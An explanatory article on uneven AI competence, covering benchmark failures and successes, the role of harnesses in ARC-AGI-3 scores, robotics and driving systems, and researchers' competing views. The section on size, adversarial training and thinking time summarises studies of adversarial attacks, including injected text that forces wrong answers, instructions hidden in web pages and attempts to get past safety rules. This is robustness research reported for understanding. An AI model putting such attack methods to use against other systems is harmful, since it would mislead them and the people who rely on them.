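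In a large model, nobody knows for certain which intermediate results a task requires or whether the model calculates them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* therefore studied small networks on an artificial task whose right answer depends on five sums calculated from a board of records. On ordinary inputs the networks were almost perfect, with predicted probabilities that differed from the correct ones by an average of less than 0.0003 bits. But on inputs constructed to test them, the probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points.

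The networks had learned only to approximate the sums. They tended to misclassify sums close to a cutoff, which explained some but not all of the wrong answers. Wu has a similar explanation for KataGo's trouble with rings. He thinks the network counts liberties by a method that works for nearly every group.

### Easy tasks that leading models still fail

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting separate regions or tangled loops, with five questions of each kind. GPT-5.5 did best, with 9 of the 85 right (10.6 per cent), and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. No model ever counted the tangled loops correctly, while the people always did.

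With so few questions, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be between about 6 and 19 per cent, far below the human score. The companies have since released much stronger models, but nobody appears to have published those models' results on this test.

A test from 25 November 2026 does include the newest models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine of them control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 71 points out of 100. OpenAI had launched this model eight days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

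GPT-6.2 Astra did very well at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without moving them. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Grasping caused most of the trouble. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

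A person who can easily load a dishwasher might also do badly if they had to write code for every movement. The controls certainly matter. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, a group called Robocurve changed Astra's control software but not the model. Astra then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five. Better controls might also help with the laundry. Real robots have done poorly at housework too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put their success rate at 12 per cent.

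As models improve, they also fail at different things. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (January 2026) tested models on office-style tasks. Weaker models failed mostly at using tools. For example, when asked to find customers in the gold or platinum loyalty tiers, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID. Stronger models had largely mastered tools and planning, and failed mainly at working out from context what the task required.

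*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes part of the problem to missing metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own work. This matters most in long tasks. If a model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making a mistake that would ruin the task if left uncorrected, and it corrects none of them, it completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). If it corrected half of these mistakes, it would succeed 61 per cent of the time. A person who makes more mistakes at individual steps can therefore be better at the whole task if they correct enough of them.

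### Failures that newer models no longer make

In 2024, leading chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. They process text in chunks of several letters, so they don't receive the spelling directly. Models that reason before answering now usually get this right.

ARC-AGI-2 was a harder case. Each puzzle in this test shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. People got 62 per cent of 13,405 recorded attempts right and took a median of 2.2 minutes. The best AI systems scored under 5 per cent when the test came out in 2025. Later that year, the winner of a competition for low-cost programs reached 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

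In July 2026 *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* used results from 2025 to present ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable human advantages. But Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2 per cent on the test in June, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind these tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The best model at the time scored 0.37 per cent, or 0.50 per cent after ARC Prize revised its figures in April.

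The score for each level of a game is

(actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets only 1 per cent of the credit, so it can't score well by trying everything. Later levels count for more. At launch, the person in the formula was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the baseline as the median number of actions among players who completed the level.

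People can solve every game, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring formula does penalise both people and models for exploring more than the baseline player.

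Scores rose very quickly in the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

A harness is the software that sends each game position to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model keep notes from one turn to the next. But in July OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn.

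OpenAI then ran the public games with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many tokens (chunks of text). ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair if a company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

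ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness also keeps the reasoning and summarises long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with this harness at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. Astra could evidently learn the games, so its lower Standard scores probably came mostly from losing what it had worked out. ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

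Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but these scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. That is still a very large improvement in about eight weeks.

### What the rise in scores shows

The results show that a model of this kind can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It tracked objects, rules and plans in a compact notation that it invented during the games. ARC Prize had expected even models that solved the games to need far more exploration than people, and acknowledged that Astra did not.

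Other companies have since caught up. By mid-November ARC Prize listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list doesn't include the harness, but its GPT-6 entry matches the Provider Adapter result. Many weaker models still do badly, and success at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't guarantee success at another. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 in November but scored only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

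Some of the improvement may have come from practice with similar games. The March release made the format public, so developers could train on games like the hidden ones without having access to them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3.

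Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, although he couldn't tell from his test what Anthropic had trained the model on. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. GPT-6 Astra seems to have no published Witness results, so nobody can say whether its improvement is equally narrow.

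In an earlier experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game it played through a harness that people had designed for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar game. Astra's 99.9 per cent is much stronger evidence of general ability, because neither of its harnesses contained strategies for particular games.

ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. A high score is also an average over games that people wrote before Astra existed, so it doesn't show how Astra would do against someone who designed games to defeat it.

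### Size, adversarial training and thinking time

Howe and colleagues studied this kind of worst-case performance directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). The team included Adam Gleave and Tom Tseng, who had both worked on the KataGo attacks. They trained language models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The largest model had about 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was more than 1,000 times the size of the smallest. An attack program then searched for text that would make a model choose the wrong class when added to the input.

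Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. More computing for the attack reliably raised its success rate, whatever the size of the model.

When the researchers trained the models on successful attacks, larger models learned from fewer examples and often coped better with new kinds of attack, but they needed more computing for each example. Across the sizes tested, when a defender doubled the computing used for this training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing to keep the same success rate.

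That difference grows with each doubling. If each doubling of the defender's compute multiplied the compute needed for an attack by 1.5, an invented figure, then after ten doublings the defender would use 1,024 times as much as at the start, and the attacker only about 58 times as much. Howe and colleagues also found that the training became more effective in larger models, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, though this did not happen in their experiments.

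In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied thinking time rather than model size, giving the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more or less time on the same tasks. In one set of tasks, the models did arithmetic while an attacker added text meant to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Other tests used altered images and misleading instructions hidden in web pages.

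Attacks generally succeeded less often when the models spent longer reasoning, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The models had no special training against these attacks. Longer reasoning helped less against some attempts to get past safety rules, especially where the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could also sometimes get a model to reason less, or to spend its time on unproductive reasoning.

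In Go, search also helps only partly, because KataGo's extra search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. Thinking for longer should help most when the model can reliably check its answer, as in arithmetic.

Reasoning models can also make mistakes because of text that a person would ignore. In 2025 Rajeev and colleagues searched for short, irrelevant sentences that made a cheaper model fail at maths problems, then added them to problems for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. One sentence, about how much cats sleep, more than doubled R1's chance of a wrong answer. Newer models may ignore that particular sentence, but a fair test would have to search for new sentences that mislead each model.

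### Driving systems built on general models

Waymo and Nvidia are building driving systems on models first trained on large amounts of text and images. Such a model may have learned from its general training that deep water is dangerous, even if it was trained on hardly any recordings of flooded roads.

In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, a research system based on Google's Gemini that takes camera images and produces a path for the car as text. They reported good results on recorded driving, but the system could handle only a few frames at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing. In December 2025 Waymo described a newer design that combines a fast network for sensor data with a slower model, derived from Gemini, for rare and complicated situations. Waymo's example was a burning vehicle on the road, which the car may have room to pass but should avoid by going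 another way.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, generates an explanation in words of what is happening and what the car will do before it plans a path. Nvidia reported up to 12 per cent better planning in difficult cases than with a comparable model that planned without the explanation.

These are the developers' own results. Waymo has also published about 4,000 recordings of rare situations on which outside teams can test their systems. Poutine, a fairly small vision-language model by Rowe and colleagues, won the 2025 competition on these recordings. Its planned paths scored close to those of the human drivers in the recordings. This is encouraging, but the test grades only a few seconds of planning, and the system never drives the car. The test therefore doesn't measure how a small error would put a real car in a worse position for its next decision.

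Xie and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with their DriveBench test in 2025. They asked 12 vision-language models questions about traffic scenes, sometimes after damaging or removing the images. Even without an image, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge and the wording of the question. Models make a similar mistake when they say that an animal in an altered picture has its usual number of legs. Most of the models tested in DriveBench were not specialised driving systems, and all are now old.

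No independent group appears to have compared how cars with and without such a model handle unfamiliar situations on public roads. Waymo's failures in 2026 don't answer the question either. The car in San Antonio detected the water and still drove into it, but Waymo hasn't said whether the model derived from Gemini affected the decision.

### Three views of the remaining gaps

Many developers expect more data and computing to close the gaps. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that deep learning can learn any distribution of data, or even "the underlying 'rules'" that produce it. If so, a large enough model should learn the rule people have in mind, because a shortcut fails on some of the data.

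The speed of recent progress supports this view. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol held the record on ARC-AGI-3 at 7.8 per cent, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, on the current trend, the test would be solved by the end of the year. That happened in September, with the Provider Adapter. But a score can rise because a model learned a general rule or because it saw enough similar examples, and Ning's puzzles suggest that Opus 5 relied partly on similar examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024, said in a 2025 podcast interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

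Other researchers think such systems lack something that more data won't supply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training examples but poorly on less similar ones. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* called for combining them with explicit symbols and rules. The title was a poor forecast, because the models have improved a lot since then.

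Marcus also made more specific predictions that year, including that no AI in 2029 would be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The robot results suggest he may be right about that, though three years remain. He could also point out that Astra did so well on ARC-AGI-3 partly by writing down explicit rules. But Astra came up with the notation for those rules itself, without engineers adding a separate system for symbols.

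Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that AI needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what an action will change. He doubts that a system can learn one from text. In a 2022 interview he gave the example of an object on a table. Everyone knows that the object moves when someone pushes the table, but he said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year. Answering a question about a table is easier than controlling a hand, though, so the dishwasher results support his general argument better than his example does.

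In a 2025 study, Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues tested whether models get right answers for the right reasons. They gave models grid puzzles like those in the first ARC test and asked them to state the rule they had used. Given the grids as text, the best models solved about as many puzzles as people did, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's and captured the intended concept less often. Given the grids as images, the models often stated a suitable rule but failed to apply it correctly. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the grids were text and understated it when they were images.

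Chollet thinks researchers should measure generalisation separately from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. A developer can raise a program's skill at almost any fixed task by giving it more practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of how it will handle the next task. For this reason, the ARC tests use puzzles that the system shouldn't have seen before, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes.

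Chollet's forecasts about language models have held up less well than his method. In 2024 he called them a dead end on the way to AGI and said OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Models developed from them have since almost completely solved all three ARC tests. He could argue that these are no longer the systems he criticised, because most of them reason at length before answering, which most chatbots in 2024 didn't do.

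His tests have nevertheless exposed gaps that earlier scores did not show. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Each new test has also lasted less time than the one before. The first, from 2019, lasted about five years, the second little more than one, and the third six months. None of the tests includes an adversary that can practise against a fixed copy of the model and design new games to defeat it, as the KataGo researchers' program could.
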